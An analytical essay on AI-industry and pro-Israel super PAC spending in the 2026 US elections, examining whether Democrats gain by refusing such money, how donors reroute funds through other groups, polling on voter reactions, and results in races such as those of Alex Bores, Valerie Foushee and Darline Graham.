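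Refusal can also win votes. Data for Progress, a progressive think tank, found that Democrats who take corporate PAC money do significantly worse against a Republican than those who reject it. A well-known incumbent may also lose little income by refusing. Jim McGovern of Massachusetts raised over $1.1 million in the 2018 cycle, the last in which he took corporate PAC money, and more than $750,000 in the first 18 months of the 2026 cycle. At that pace he would raise about $1 million over the full two years.

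These experiences apply only partly to LTF. A campaign that turns down corporate PAC money loses cash it could have spent on staff or rent, but LTF gives campaigns no cash. A candidate who disavows LTF would have to raise more only if it withdrew its ads and she wanted to replace them. To match Think Big's spending on her, Hoyle would have needed 84 people to give the $3,500 maximum for the primary. Somewhat fewer would have been enough, because campaigns pay less than super PACs for television time.

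Progressives whom LTF might attack have the different problem of raising enough money to defend themselves. Delia Ramirez of Illinois, who would never accept help from such super PACs, told NOTUS that she has to keep money in the bank in case AIPAC, the AI industry or crypto groups support a primary challenger, because "it's really hard to beat $30 million".

### When the ads cost more votes than they win

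A simple inequality can illustrate the choice. LTF's support helps a candidate if

*g* > *n* × *s*

where *g* is the number of votes the ads win for her, *n* is the number of her supporters who learn who paid for them, and *s* is the share of those people who abandon her as a result. In the invented examples below, the ads always win her 2,000 votes.

| Situation | Supporters who learn who paid (*n*) | Share who leave (*s*) | Votes lost | Net effect |
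|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few people know, and she says nothing | 10,000 | 10 per cent | 1,000 | +1,000 |
| Many people know, and she says nothing | 30,000 | 10 per cent | 3,000 | −1,000 |
| Many people know, and she has refused the support | 30,000 | 4 per cent | 1,200 | +800 |

A public refusal has little effect on *g*, because LTF can keep running the ads and the ads can still persuade people. It affects *s* more, because voters who hear that AI investors paid for the ads also hear that the candidate objected, so fewer of them hold the money against her. If 30,000 supporters already know about the money, refusing saves her 1,800 votes.

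Refusing can also backfire, because news coverage of the refusal can alert more supporters to the money. If only 10,000 supporters knew about it and her refusal raises that number to 30,000, she loses 1,200 votes instead of 1,000. She would have done slightly better to keep quiet, which may be why Menendez and Torres said so little. The inequality also leaves out the risks that LTF might cancel its ads or help her opponent next time.

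LTF's opponents can change this calculation by making it riskier for candidates to stay silent. More voters learn about the money through trackers and rivals' attacks. In October the Guardrails Alliance also began campaigning against AI-backed candidates of both parties in competitive districts (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). But the voters who hear these attacks also have to care. Transformer argues that candidates could accept Fairshake's help in 2024 with little trouble because crypto mattered less to voters than the cost of living.

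A candidate who rejected only LTF's support could still be attacked over AI money. In California, Saikat Chakrabarti criticized Scott Wiener, his opponent for a House seat, for having Public First's support, even though Wiener had written the state's AI transparency law and Public First wants stricter rules.

### Where House leaders and party committees stood

House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries said in September that Congress needed to regulate AI. About 100 campaign staffers urged party leaders that month to reject LTF's support, but Jeffries does not appear to have asked candidates to refuse it.

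It would have been awkward for Jeffries to tell Democrats to refuse all AI money, because he would have been criticising people he had chosen to write the party's AI policy. The co-chairs of his AI commission included Gottheimer, whom LTF endorsed, and Valerie Foushee, whom Anthropic's allies helped in her primary. Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026) reported that advocacy groups complained to Jeffries in January that the commission's leaders had deep ties to big technology companies. Goldstein's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan* (2026) later found that AI super PACs had given members of the commission unusually large support.

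The American Prospect took the appointments as a sign that Jeffries was open to the industry's demands. It noted that he had already travelled to Northern California to reassure technology executives that Democrats did not threaten their businesses. A more sympathetic explanation is that he was trying to hold together a divided party. Axios described some Democrats who wanted to challenge technology billionaires and oppose data centres, and others who wanted to be friendlier to innovation. Casar himself told NOTUS that a party leader has "to manage all different wings of the party".

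The party's committees had their own reasons to avoid the subject. Neither the DCCC nor House Majority PAC, the super PAC allied with House Democratic leaders, seems to have announced a policy on donations from AI executives. House Majority PAC, like LTF, depends on unlimited contributions, so it could not easily tell candidates that such money is corrupting.

### Casar's super PAC legislation and his agenda for 2027

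Casar proposes limiting contributions to super PACs in response to Democrats who fear being outspent. He told NOTUS in August that there was "still a structural problem" with money in politics. The Congressional Progressive Caucus made such limits one of its priorities for a Democratic majority. An earlier version of his agenda called for banning super PACs. Casar said Jeffries had been "very open" to that agenda, though this fell short of a promise to hold a vote on every part of it.

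Summer Lee of Pennsylvania leads the Abolish Super PACs Act in the House. Its co-sponsors include Foushee, Grace Meng of New York and Mike Thompson of California, all of whom take corporate PAC money. Supporting the bill while taking the money is consistent, because a law would limit their opponents' backers as well as their own, while a candidate who refuses money unilaterally limits only herself.

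Contribution limits would greatly affect LTF, because four people gave it nearly all its money. Under the $5,000 annual limit for ordinary PACs, those four could have given it at most $20,000 a year in total.

But a future law did not help a candidate deciding whether to refuse LTF in 2026, and this one may never take effect. Opponents would immediately challenge it in court under *SpeechNow*, the ruling that allowed unlimited gifts to super PACs. Trump could also veto the bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers.

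Democrats won both chambers in November, including 260 of the 435 House seats. The next day Casar called for them to pass populist legislation "every week" (Dayen, 2026, *Progressive Caucus Wants to Deliver on Democratic Promises*). In a memo to his caucus that week, he proposed to pass progressive bills, hold Trump to his populist economic promises, and use congressional oversight against corporations as well as the administration. Casar thought the large majority would give progressives more influence, according to Mollman (2026, *Progressives lay out plan to test Trump on his economic promises*). Democrats could lose 42 of their votes and still pass a bill, so the members LTF had endorsed could not block AI legislation in the House by themselves. They could still influence it in committees and on Jeffries's commission, where far fewer people make the decisions.

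By December, Casar was presenting his agenda as the whole party's. According to The Gilmer Mirror's *As Democrats take Congress, Greg Casar pitches his caucus’ progressive agenda* (2026), a republished Texas Tribune story, he expected a minimum wage of $20 to $25 an hour and a ban on stock trading by politicians to be the two major measures that passed early in 2027. Neither concerns super PACs. He also wanted federal money for child care, higher overtime pay, and action against technology companies that use AI and personal data to raise prices. Jeffries, the incoming speaker, had committed to expanding Medicare and bringing up a bill to make forming unions easier.

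Casar will meet Jeffries every week and can use those meetings to ask for a vote on super PACs. Under the strategy Dayen describes, a veto would not end the effort, because Democrats would pass popular bills in 2027 and 2028 and campaign again on any that Trump rejects.

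## Money that a refusal does not reach

If a Democrat refuses support from AIPAC or LTF, that donor can still help her through a group with a different name, as AIPAC did in several Democratic primaries after its name became a liability. Rival donors from the same industry can also support her, as Public First supported Valerie Foushee in North Carolina.

### Elect Chicago Women

Super PACs may give one another unlimited sums. By the end of May 2026, UDP and Democratic Majority for Israel had given almost $8 million to nine other groups, more than a quarter of what the two had spent on the year's races, according to Dayen (2026). The American Prospect (2026) explains that they did this because AIPAC's money could make a weak candidate competitive, but could do more harm than good if voters knew where it came from.

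In February UDP gave $5.3 million to Elect Chicago Women and Affordable Chicago Now, two new groups whose names don't suggest a link to Israel. The groups spent on four House primaries in Illinois. Axios found that Elect Chicago Women alone spent $9.8 million, all of it supporting Melissa Bean and Laura Fine.

Super PACs report their donors more slowly than their ad purchases. Groups that file monthly have until the 20th to list the previous month's donations. Elect Chicago Women received $4 million from UDP on 2 February and did not have to disclose it until three days after the 17 March primary, according to Valor Institute (2026), a research digest that credits a local newspaper. Reporters had described AIPAC's role weeks earlier, but opponents could not yet cite a filing.

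UDP had already benefited from this schedule in Oregon in 2024. On 1 May it gave $1 million to the 314 Action Fund, which backs Democrats with scientific or medical training. OPB (2024) reported that the fund spent more than $2.2 million on ads for Maxine Dexter, a doctor who won a House primary on 21 May. The donation became public on 20 June. If UDP had given the money one day earlier, the fund would have had to report it by 20 May, the day before the vote.

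Brian Romick, president of Democratic Majority for Israel's PAC, defends ads on domestic subjects by saying that groups have to win races and talk about "the issues that voters care about" (Weigel, 2026, *Democratic primaries get an even bigger AIPAC problem*). His argument explains why the ads discuss the cost of living, but not why the money passes through other groups first.

### Ala Stanford and the 314 Action Fund

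In 2026 the 314 Action Fund supported Ala Stanford, a paediatric surgeon running for an open House seat in Philadelphia. Orso reports in *Ala Stanford gets $1.4 million boost from national super PAC* that the fund's ads promoted her work vaccinating people during the COVID-19 pandemic. At a forum in March, Stanford denied accepting AIPAC money, directly or through the fund.

In April, Drop Site News, a left-leaning news site, reported that AIPAC was secretly financing Stanford. It found that the fund had received $500,000 from the Kimbark Foundation, a nonprofit that had registered in Delaware only in December. Kimbark's only other known donation was $500,000 to EDW Action Fund, a group that supports Democratic women and had received money from UDP in 2024. Stanford's campaign had also taken about $27,000 from major AIPAC donors through Democracy Engine, a payment platform that AIPAC uses.

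This evidence is weaker than the evidence from Illinois, where filings show UDP's own transfers. Here the filings show that Kimbark paid the fund, but not who paid Kimbark, and Drop Site acknowledged that it could not identify the foundation's donor. AIPAC's involvement is inferred from Kimbark's associations. The individual donations are on record, but AIPAC donors can also give to a candidate on their own initiative. Common Dreams' *Dem Candidate for Philly House Seat Caught Hiding Over $500K* stated the inference as fact in its headline and added that Stanford had hidden the money, although a candidate may not know who funds a super PAC that supports her.

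AIPAC denied any role in the race, according to Drop Site News' *Super PAC Network Backing Connie Chan Received Hundreds of Thousands from AIPAC*. Erik Polyak, who runs 314 Action, told Weigel that the group had accepted nothing from AIPAC or its affiliates in two years. His denial is less credible because in 2024 he demanded a retraction from a reporter who had correctly connected the group with AIPAC.

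The timing also differed from Oregon's. Kimbark gave in March, so its donation became public in April, about a month before the vote. By then the fund had spent most of its money. It had spent $2.3 million for Stanford by 2 April, according to a filing with the FEC (2026), and $2.6 million by 21 April, according to Drop Site.

In a poll from 15 to 20 April, none of the primary voters asked about Stanford mentioned AIPAC. In another, from 30 April to 2 May, 39 per cent named AIPAC or Israel as something they disliked about her, and 38 per cent identified her as AIPAC's candidate. Weigel attributes the change partly to the report and partly to Stanford's refusal at a forum to call Israel's actions in Gaza genocide. She lost to Chris Rabb, a progressive state representative, though Weigel thinks her campaign had faltered for several reasons.

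Rerouting a donation does not always protect a candidate from the donor's reputation. Uncertainty about who gave the money also makes an accusation hard to disprove. In Philadelphia, voters penalised Stanford for a connection that nobody had proved, and Polyak complained that opponents now shouted "AIPAC" at every candidate his group supported.

Ryan Grim, a co-founder of Drop Site, proposed that the parties require AIPAC to spend only through its regular super PAC and then "let voters decide". This would help both voters and candidates who are wrongly accused. But a party rule could not bind a foundation whose donors are unknown.

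### Shared allies in California, Minnesota and New York

Pro-Israel groups also gave to established organisations that have other priorities. Women Vote, the super PAC of EMILYs List, supports Democratic women who favour abortion rights, and BOLD America supports Hispanic candidates. These groups conceal a donor's role less completely than a new group does, because they would probably have supported some of the same candidates anyway. But that also makes it hard to tell what the donor's money changed.

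In Minnesota's 2nd district, pro-Israel groups spent millions supporting Matt Klein. *Super PACs Find It Hard to Shake Partnerships With AIPAC* (Dayen, 2026) explains that his opponent, Kaela Berg, had support from super PACs that had worked with the same groups. One was Women Vote, which had taken $650,000 from Democratic Majority for Israel. Counting that donation against Berg would have helped Klein, the candidate the pro-Israel groups preferred.

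California had two such races. Dayen (2026) reports in *The AIPAC Universe Comes Together for Sequel in California* that almost every pro-Israel super PAC backed Melissa Hernandez in a special House election in the Bay Area, though she had lost to Aisha Wahab by more than 20 points in two earlier rounds. In San Francisco, a new super PAC supporting Connie Chan was affiliated with EDW Action Fund and could share its money. UDP had given EDW $1 million that spring. An adviser to EDW's sister committee denied that the first $250,000 was meant for a particular California candidate, but would not say whom it was for.

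| Race | What filings show | What reporters inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, four House seats | UDP gave $5.3 million to two new groups | That AIPAC's network was behind most of their other money |
| Philadelphia | Kimbark gave $500,000 to the 314 Action Fund | That AIPAC was behind Kimbark |
| San Francisco | UDP gave $1 million to EDW Action Fund | That some of it paid for ads supporting Chan |
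| Minnesota's 2nd district | Democratic Majority for Israel gave Women Vote $650,000 | That this tied Berg's supporters to the pro-Israel groups |
| New York's 13th district | UDP gave BOLD America $650,000 in May | That UDP also paid for much of the group's other spending |

BOLD America had $246,000 at the end of April, received $650,000 from UDP in May, and then spent $2.8 million supporting Representative Adriano Espaillat in New York. Dayen reasoned that about $1.9 million had to come from somewhere else, and he thought UDP was the most likely source. He was right that UDP would give more, and its donations to the group had reached $1.55 million by August. But those donations and the April balance still leave about $1 million of the spending unexplained.

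A race in Omaha shows that refusing can affect what a donor does. Democratic Majority for Israel cancelled the ads it was running for Denise Powell after learning that she had publicly rejected support from pro-Israel groups. New Democrat Majority, a super PAC allied with House moderates, then increased its own spending on her by the same amount, so her refusal did not reduce the advertising for her. Dayen found no record of a payment between the two groups, so the match may reflect only a shared wish to see her win.

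### Leading the Future's affiliates and ads

LTF has had less need to reroute its money. Its affiliates have uninformative names, but LTF acknowledges them and their filings list it as a donor, so a reporter can trace an ad from American Mission to LTF in one step. LTF relies more on ads that give voters no reason to check who funded them.

American Mission spent about $372,000 to air its ad for Chris Gober in Texas and accounted for nearly half of all advertising supporting him in the Republican primary, according to The Texas Tribune. The ad came closest to mentioning AI when it praised his support for investing in technology to "defeat China". Another American Mission ad said that Jessica Steinmann, a Republican running near Houston, would "promote and advance American innovation", support the police, and make life more affordable. Both candidates won their nominations.

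Casar's appeal to Democrats could not affect either race. In Texas, his home state, LTF spent only on Republicans until at least mid-March. Brian Roberts, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, told the Tribune that AI super PACs choose candidates who already agree with them. If he is right, LTF loses little when Democrats who want strict regulation refuse its help.

If LTF's name became as damaging as AIPAC's, the group could copy AIPAC's methods. If it donated to a friendly Democratic group early in the month before a primary, the donation might not appear in filings until after the vote. AI Money Watch and QuitGPT's tracker would then have to rely on circumstantial evidence, as Drop Site did in Philadelphia.

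### Public First Action and the Guardrails Alliance

Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First Action in November 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*. The nonprofit does not have to name its donors. Its three super PACs are Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans, and Public First PAC for both. Besides defending state AI laws, the group wants legal protection for whistleblowers and a requirement that companies tell the authorities about advanced models before releasing them.

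Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to the nonprofit Public First Action in February 2026, saying "We don't want to sit on the sidelines while these policies are developed" (Urwin, *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*). According to Axios, Anthropic had given nothing more by the end of June, when the nonprofit said it had raised $80 million in all (*AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026).

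In the spring, Anthropic told Transformer that it had barred the nonprofit from using its donation to influence federal elections, though most news outlets had assumed the money would pay for election ads. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reports that Anthropic disclosed this only after being asked whether the gift complied with a law against political contributions by government contractors. If Anthropic's account is correct, calling Jobs and Democracy "Anthropic's super PAC" is as imprecise as calling LTF OpenAI's.

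The restriction may matter less than it seems. Lawyers generally take the tax rules to mean that a nonprofit of this kind must spend less than half its money on election campaigns. If Public First Action spent all $80 million, just under $40 million could go to elections and the rest would have to go to work such as public education. Anthropic's $20 million can cover about half of that non-election spending, leaving other donors' money free for ads. Anthropic's staff can also give personally. Axios reported that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First PAC $1 million in the second quarter. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave it more than $2 million that quarter, and Public First Action gave Jobs and Democracy nearly $10 million.

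The side of the AI industry that favours stricter rules sometimes outspends the other. In the New York primary where LTF attacked Alex Bores, super PACs on that side spent $19 million supporting him, more than twice what LTF spent, according to Fortune (2026).

The Guardrails Alliance, which also supports stricter rules, has less wealthy donors. It started in June with about $5 million from technology workers, unions and parents, according to The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech’s $100M war chest* (2026). *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that seven OpenAI employees gave it more than $215,000. Their money comes from the AI industry, but few people would call it "AI billionaires' money".

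### Valerie Foushee

In February, hundreds of residents of North Carolina's 4th district, where a developer had proposed a large data centre, signed an open letter asking candidates to reject AI industry money. Nida Allam agreed. Foushee had not agreed by 20 February, according to The American Prospect (2026), and she did not answer when a high school student asked her about it.

Jobs and Democracy's ads began soon afterwards. The group spent $1.6 million, nearly three times what Foushee's campaign had reported raising by 11 February. Foushee won by about 1,200 votes. Allam wrote as she conceded, "The AI lobby just bought its first seat in Congress," according to NOTUS's *Rep. Valerie Foushee Defeats a Primary Challenge From the Left*. The ads may have decided a race that close, but several other groups also spent large sums for each candidate.

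Valerie Foushee said before the vote that contributions did not influence her work. Afterwards she thanked voters for rejecting "baseless attacks from out-of-state groups" and listed regulating AI and overturning *Citizens United* among her priorities. She does not appear to have disavowed the ads, and her campaign had posted a message listing what voters needed to see "IMMEDIATELY" on television, including that she "can't be bought". Such messages to outside groups are known as red boxing, and this one makes it harder to argue that the ads had nothing to do with her.

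Before the primary, Dayen (2026) objected that Public First was supporting a co-chair of the House Democrats' AI commission, and Andrabi made the same objection afterwards. Public First was also running $300,000 in ads praising another co-chair, Josh Gottheimer. Both co-chairs had a conflict of interest, even if the ads did not change either one's positions.

Foushee's record since then gives little sign that the ads bought her loyalty to Anthropic. Five days before the primary, with the ads running, she called reports that Anthropic was weakening its safety commitments "deeply troubling" in her office's *AI Commission Co-Chair Foushee Slams Pentagon Pressure on Anthropic Over Mass Surveillance* (2026). She was an original co-sponsor of Casar's bill, which would tax Anthropic along with its competitors. She also signed Casar's letter demanding information from Anthropic about security incidents,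 according to his office. But Public First wants stricter rules too, so her support for regulation doesn't show that she is independent of it. Her co-sponsorship of the tax bill is better evidence, because the tax would cost Anthropic money.

Casar does not appear to have commented on the ads. The Congressional Progressive Caucus, which he chairs, had endorsed Foushee before the ads aired. In late summer, however, his office criticised both Anthropic and OpenAI for refusing to give Congress information.

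Whether Casar's appeal covers the ads depends on which of his statements one uses. In the August interview that Common Dreams reported, he criticised only billionaires who lobby against regulation, but in September he told Democrats to reject "AI billionaires' money" without that qualification. Amodei, whose stake in Anthropic is worth billions, fits the later wording, but he donated his $1 million after Foushee's primary. Public First Action does not disclose its donors, so outsiders cannot tell whether another billionaire helped pay for her ads. A voter who heard only the September appeal could still reasonably expect it to cover the ads.

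Foushee also benefited from money that may have been connected to AIPAC's supporters. Article One PAC spent $600,000 on her primary, and its only disclosed donor was an obscure nonprofit, the Guzman Foundation, according to Moore (2026). Drop Site later linked the foundation to Robert Granieri, a financier who had given UDP $250,000 in 2023. Dayen thought Foushee would have broken her promise to reject AIPAC's support if AIPAC was behind the group. That seems too strict, since a past donor to AIPAC is not AIPAC itself, and she could hardly refuse money whose source she had no way to learn.

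### American Priorities and the charge of inconsistency

Allam had help from American Priorities, a super PAC formed to offset pro-Israel spending in Democratic primaries. By June the group was also using an estimated $2 million to support Claire Valdez and Darializa Avila Chevalier, two democratic socialists running for the House in New York City. Both had campaigned against super PACs. Valdez's rivals accused her of breaking a pledge to reject super PAC spending, according to Jewish Insider's *Progressive anti-Israel super PAC backs candidates*. *New Progressive Playbook* (Rosen, 2026) describes the approach as denouncing super PACs while accepting their help.

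Avila Chevalier answered, "I control my campaign and the money that my campaign receives." She was right about the law, but a Democrat with LTF's support can say the same thing. Valdez gave a better answer, saying that the AI industry, the crypto industry and AIPAC were spending heavily and that some people were countering them "by also spending money". On this view, progressives object to what a donor wants from Congress. Andrabi makes a similar argument when he calls the three lobbies right-wing groups that protect their own profits, although he counts Anthropic among them.

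The donors to American Priorities complicate this defence. A co-founder of TeraWulf, which is building AI data centres in New York State, gave $250,000, although Valdez and Avila Chevalier both want a national moratorium on building them. Another donor gave $525,000 and, according to Espaillat, had supported the Republican governor of Texas. Progressives had attacked AIPAC for taking money from Republican donors.

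Valdez and Avila Chevalier can fairly reply that they still support the moratorium, so the data centre executive's money has not changed their position. But Foushee can make the same defence, since she accepted help from one side of the AI industry and then proposed to tax all of it. The argument about agendas also does not justify a general objection to super PACs, such as Casar's complaint that they keep politicians beholden to donors. A candidate who thinks large donations corrupt whoever benefits from them has a reason to disavow American Priorities too.

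## What polls and election results show

In October 2026, less than a month before the midterms, an advocacy group's poll suggested that AI money had already become a bigger liability than AIPAC money. The election results give Casar's prediction less support. LTF lost some expensive races, but each loss has another plausible explanation, and two Democrats it endorsed, Josh Gottheimer and Ritchie Torres, won re-election.

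### The October poll

Guardrails Action, an advocacy group allied with the Guardrails Alliance, surveyed more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, three states with close Senate races. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) covered the poll on 8 October. A later article, *AI Billionaires Are Flooding Money Into Politics to Influence Elections* (Landymore, 2026), reports that three quarters of the voters said they would be less likely to support a candidate who had taken a donation from an AI super PAC. A quarter said they would switch parties to vote for someone who took a strong stance against AI companies and data centre construction. Charlie Blaettler of the Guardrails Alliance said AI super PACs were "more toxic with voters than Wall Street, cryptocurrency or AIPAC".

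The Guardrails Alliance was campaigning against AI-backed candidates at the time, so it stood to gain if politicians believed the poll. That is no reason to dismiss the result, since a random sample of 3,000 has a margin of error of about two percentage points, far too small to explain a figure of 75 per cent. But Landymore doesn't give the question wording or the results by party, and both affect what the poll means.

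Casar predicted that LTF would become as toxic as AIPAC for Democrats, and AIPAC's troubles are mostly in Democratic primaries. A poll of all likely voters also includes Republicans, who object to AIPAC much less. In a hypothetical sample split evenly between the parties, AIPAC's support might put off 85 per cent of Democrats and 35 per cent of Republicans, or 60 per cent overall. If an AI super PAC's support put off 75 per cent of both, AI money would look worse overall, even though AIPAC's support would be more damaging in a Democratic primary. Nobody can rule out a pattern like this without the results by party.

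If the pollsters used the phrase "accepted a donation", that is also a problem, because super PACs don't donate to candidates. The phrase suggests that the candidate agreed to take the money, and she might lose fewer votes over ads she never requested.

### Why voters react more strongly in a survey

Pollsters tell respondents who the donor is, but people watching a television ad see only the words "Think Big" for a few seconds. A Democrat who liked Think Big's anti-MAGA ad for Ben McAdams in Utah had little reason to look up who paid for it.

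The survey question also leaves out almost everything else that matters in an election. Voters usually know a candidate's party and something about her opponent, but the only thing respondents know about this hypothetical candidate is unfavorable. Disapproving of her has no consequences, whereas a Democrat who rejects a real nominee over her donors may help elect a Republican.

"Less likely" is also a vague answer, because it includes people who would never have voted for the candidate and people who would hesitate but still vote for her. In a hypothetical electorate of 100,000, 75,000 people might say that AI money would make them less likely to support her. If a fifth of them hear about the money before they vote, and one in ten of those 15,000 people changes their vote as a result, the candidate loses 1,500 votes, or 1.5 per cent of the electorate. That is far below the poll's 75 per cent,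 but more than the margin by which Valerie Foushee won her primary.

Pollsters get better evidence when they ask what people dislike about a real candidate and let them bring up the donor themselves. Pollsters in Philadelphia asked about Ala Stanford this way and found that AIPAC quickly became a common objection to her. A similar result for a candidate with LTF's support would show that voters had learned about the money and remembered it.

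An experiment could measure the effect of knowing who paid for an ad without asking voters to predict their own behaviour. Researchers could show one group an LTF ad as it aired and a second group the same ad with an explanation of who paid for it, then compare the groups' opinions of the candidate. A third group could be told that the candidate had disavowed the ad, which would test whether refusing LTF's support wins votes back. The Data for Progress finding that Democrats do worse if they take corporate PAC money cannot settle this, because a campaign chooses whether to accept a PAC's cheque but does not control LTF's ads.

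Disliking AI money also did not make voters trust Democrats on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported on a September New York Times/Siena poll in which voters trusted Republicans slightly more than Democrats to handle the technology, the only favorable result for Republicans in the poll. Casar had argued that Democrats would gain votes by clearly siding with workers against the industry. Six weeks later, either Democrats had not taken that side clearly enough or most voters had not noticed.

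Some Democrats tried to change this late in the campaign. On 29 October, Curi (2026) reported in *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* that they had spent $4 million on ads attacking Republican incumbents over AI in four swing House districts. With five days left, the ads had little time to change a party's reputation, but the people who paid for them evidently believed that AI could move votes in a close race.

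### Alex Bores in New York

LTF's attack on Alex Bores is the best-known test of AI money in a Democratic primary. Bores, a state assemblyman who once worked for Palantir, co-sponsored New York's RAISE Act, which requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. In October 2025 he entered the race to succeed retiring Representative Jerrold Nadler in the 12th district. The district covers central Manhattan and has the highest income per person of any in the country, according to WYSU (2026).

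LTF made Bores its first target the following month. In one early ad, it argued that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). LTF told voters what it wanted in this ad, which most AI super PAC ads don't do, and that made it easy for Bores to present himself as the candidate the industry feared.

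Estimates of the spending vary, but AI groups spent more supporting Bores than opposing him. Stan reports that LTF spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge puts the two networks' total at $21.3 million, and WYSU reports more than $29 million from AI and technology groups on both sides. The largest figure probably includes committees outside the two networks, such as You Can Push Back, a crypto-aligned group that Axios lists among Bores's supporters.

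Bores finished second in June to Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety rules, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before LTF attacked him, and that the backlash took him "to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". Several journalists had said much the same before the vote. In November, Weigel (2025) wrote in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that Bores had been nowhere near the front of the field and that the attack had helped him. The day before the primary, Piper (2026) argued in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that the crypto industry's methods did not work for AI.

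The attack made Bores better known. But he had been running for only about a month when it began, and a new candidate in a crowded field can rise from single digits without any backlash. He then benefited from roughly $15 million of friendly advertising. LTF's attack may have attracted that money. If so, it helped him mostly by bringing in rival donors. Casar's prediction depends on voters punishing AI money, but spending by a second group of AI donors may explain much of Bores's rise.

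His defeat is equally weak evidence that LTF's ads succeeded. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, campaigned on AI safety and supported a moratorium on building data centres. As a former aide to Nadler, the retiring congressman, he could also appeal to Nadler's supporters. Voters who wanted AI regulation could choose either man, so the result does not show that the electorate rejected it.

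When Axios asked LTF co-founder Josh Vlasto about the loss, he did not claim credit and said LTF would keep backing candidates who support a national framework. Calvin thought the lack of celebration showed that LTF knew it was not responsible. LTF may also have seen little to celebrate in Lasher's victory, because it had spent $8 million to keep one sponsor of the RAISE Act out of Congress and Lasher was also a sponsor.

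LTF may still have benefited by frightening other politicians, because a legislator considering a similar bill knows that it could bring millions of dollars of hostile ads. But given Lasher's success, a cautious Democrat could conclude that supporting AI regulation is safe as long as someone else is its most prominent champion.

### Illinois and Ritchie Torres

In the Illinois primaries on 17 March, LTF's Democratic affiliate, Think Big, backed two former members of Congress who were trying to return, Melissa Bean and Jesse Jackson Jr. Bean won, but Jackson lost even though LTF's affiliates had spent $1.4 million to help him.

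Neither result is strong evidence of how voters saw AI money. Jackson had resigned from Congress in 2012 and gone to prison for spending campaign funds on himself, which gave voters a more obvious reason to reject him. Bean also had help from the AIPAC-funded group Elect Chicago Women, so her victory can't be attributed to LTF alone. Her win does show that a Democrat could win a primary with the support of both lobbies, at least when one of them used a different name.

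AI and crypto money became "a lightning rod" in the Illinois primaries, according to Fortune (2026), even though the industries avoided talking about themselves in their ads. In the clearest example, the crypto super PAC Fairshake spent more than $10 million against Juliana Stratton, the lieutenant governor, who was running for the Senate. Fairshake and an affiliate spent millions more supporting her main rivals for the nomination, Raja Krishnamoorthi and Robin Kelly. Stratton won the primary and then the seat. White wrote in the spring that it was unclear whether such defeats were the start of a backlash or the industry had just attacked strong candidates. The same doubt applies to any single race.

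By late May, Axios judged that crypto and AI groups had "largely succeeded" in helping the candidates they preferred. The progressives who won by attacking outside money had concentrated on AIPAC. This supports one part of Casar's August prediction, that LTF was not yet as toxic as AIPAC. The campaign against LTF still had far to go, with five months left before the election.

Torres's primary in the Bronx got much less attention than Bores's. White reports in *Election results* that AI and crypto super PACs together spent $2.83 million supporting Torres in the primary. His spokesman had avoided a reporter's specific questions about LTF, but Torres still won both the primary and the general election. His voters may not have known about the money or may have had other reasons to support him.

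### Data centres in Utah and South Carolina

In several races, AI itself was a bigger issue than AI money, and the two are easy to confuse. Republican Doug Fiefia won a Utah state Senate race after months of criticising AI super PACs and technology oligarchs. The White House had pressed him to drop a bill on AI transparency, according to Axios. In the same week's primaries, Representative Blake Moore of Utah defeated Karianne Lisonbee, a state legislator who had made Moore's position on the proposed Stratos data centre central to her campaign. Moore, who did not oppose the project, stressed that data centres matter for national security and said local communities should have a say over water and other resources.

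Axios concluded from these races and Bores's that challenging the industry was not proving politically toxic. This is a weaker claim than Casar's, because criticising AI companies could be safe for candidates even if the companies' support doesn't hurt those who receive it.

The industry's worst result in November was in South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to LTF spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate. According to Stan, this was the most the AI networks spent on any competitive general election race. Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and became the first Democrat the state had elected to the Senate since 1998.

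Andrews's nickname for Graham was about data centres and did not mention her donors. A voter who opposed data centres had a reason to reject Graham whether or not LTF advertised for her. LTF chooses candidates who share its views, so it is hard to separate the effect of its money from the effect of their policies. If those views are unpopular, LTF's candidates will tend to lose votes even when nobody knows who paid for their ads.

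Ballot measures are better evidence of what voters thought about data centres, because people voted on the question without also choosing a party. Stan reports that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 measures on the same day. Opponents may have chosen places where they expected to win, but such a lopsided result still suggests strong opposition. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats win. Progressives therefore had a popular issue in 2026, but it was not necessarily the one Casar had emphasised.

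### LTF's results by type of race

LTF's results look very different in primaries, safe seats and close general elections. The table gives the main examples from the 50 races in which it spent money and from the candidates it endorsed.

| Type of race | Results | What else could explain them |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic primaries | Bores lost, as LTF wanted; Bean and Torres won; Jackson lost | Strong rivals, other donors and the candidates' own histories |
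| Republican primaries | Chris Gober and Jessica Steinmann won in Texas | Republican voters had little objection to the industry's goals |
| General elections in safe Democratic seats | Gottheimer and Torres won | Their party almost always wins these districts |
| Competitive general elections | Graham lost | Democrats did well nationally, and she was associated with data centres |

LTF spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, according to Stan, who cites WIRED. That is roughly a quarter of its independent expenditures, so most of the money went into primaries. Nearly half of the general election spending was in South Carolina.

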